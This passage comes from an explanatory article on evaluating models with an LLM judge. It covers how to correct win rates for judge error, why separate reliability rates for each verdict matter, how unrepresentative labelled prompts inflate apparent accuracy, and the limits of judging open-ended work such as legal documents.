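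Another common correction subtracts the judge's average error on the labelled prompts from its overall win rate. In this example it also gives 53%, but its margin of 8.0 points is wider than the margin without the judge. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, likewise found that learning what value to assign each verdict generally works better than plain subtraction. Whether a judge adds precision depends on its quality and the task. According to *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025), GPT-4.1 mini was already good enough to add precision on AlpacaEval.

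Sood suggests a symmetric curve for m, so that a verdict for A counts as much as a verdict for B. This can leave a bias towards one model in place. In the example, the judge agreed with the experts on 136 of the 200 prompts, or 68%. A symmetric correction would treat each verdict as 68% reliable and give A a win rate of 57.2%. But the judge's choices of A were less reliable than its choices of B, a difference that shows only when a separate rate is calculated for each.

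The correction also depends on the labelled prompts resembling the rest, because labels from easy comparisons would make the judge look far more reliable than it is on close ones. Sood reanalysed a public dataset in which GPT-4.1 nano was the cheap judge and GPT-5 supplied the trusted labels. On 49 pairs of answers to the same prompts, the judge declared 23 ties and agreed with GPT-5 on 22 of the other 26. But 18 of those 26 involved a model that was deliberately unhelpful. The judge agreed with GPT-5 on all 18 of these and on four of the other eight, which is no better than chance.

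### Work without an answer key

Remeli and Hardt leave open whether their result extends to tasks without known answers. Their echo experiment gives a reason for doubt, because echo had a clear effect only when correctness could not decide between the answers. Comparisons of essays or business plans may be more like that case, and nobody can check whether the cues a judge uses there still correlate with quality. Remeli and Hardt's prompt also asked specifically about correctness, whereas a judge of open-ended work has to decide what matters.

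A judge can also identify the more able model without assessing its work properly. In an example from the study of solved benchmarks, two models correctly answered a question about a simple quantum system. The judge preferred the stronger model's answer whichever came first, and praised its derivation as rigorous. It did not mention that the derivation contained a false statement. An answer key for harder problems could confirm that the judge had picked the stronger model, but not that it had read the derivation carefully.

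Trusted labels use people's opinions instead of an answer key. Snorkel AI's *JudgmentBench* (2026) has 30 legal tasks with 1,539 scores and 1,530 pairwise preferences from practising lawyers. A judge calibrated on those preferences could estimate how often lawyers would choose one model's work over another's, but it could not show whether the lawyers had missed the same error in both documents or whether the preferred document was good enough to use. Labels that record whether work is acceptable may need regular updating because the standard can change. Chen and colleagues suggest asking people in every comparison which answer is better and whether each is acceptable.
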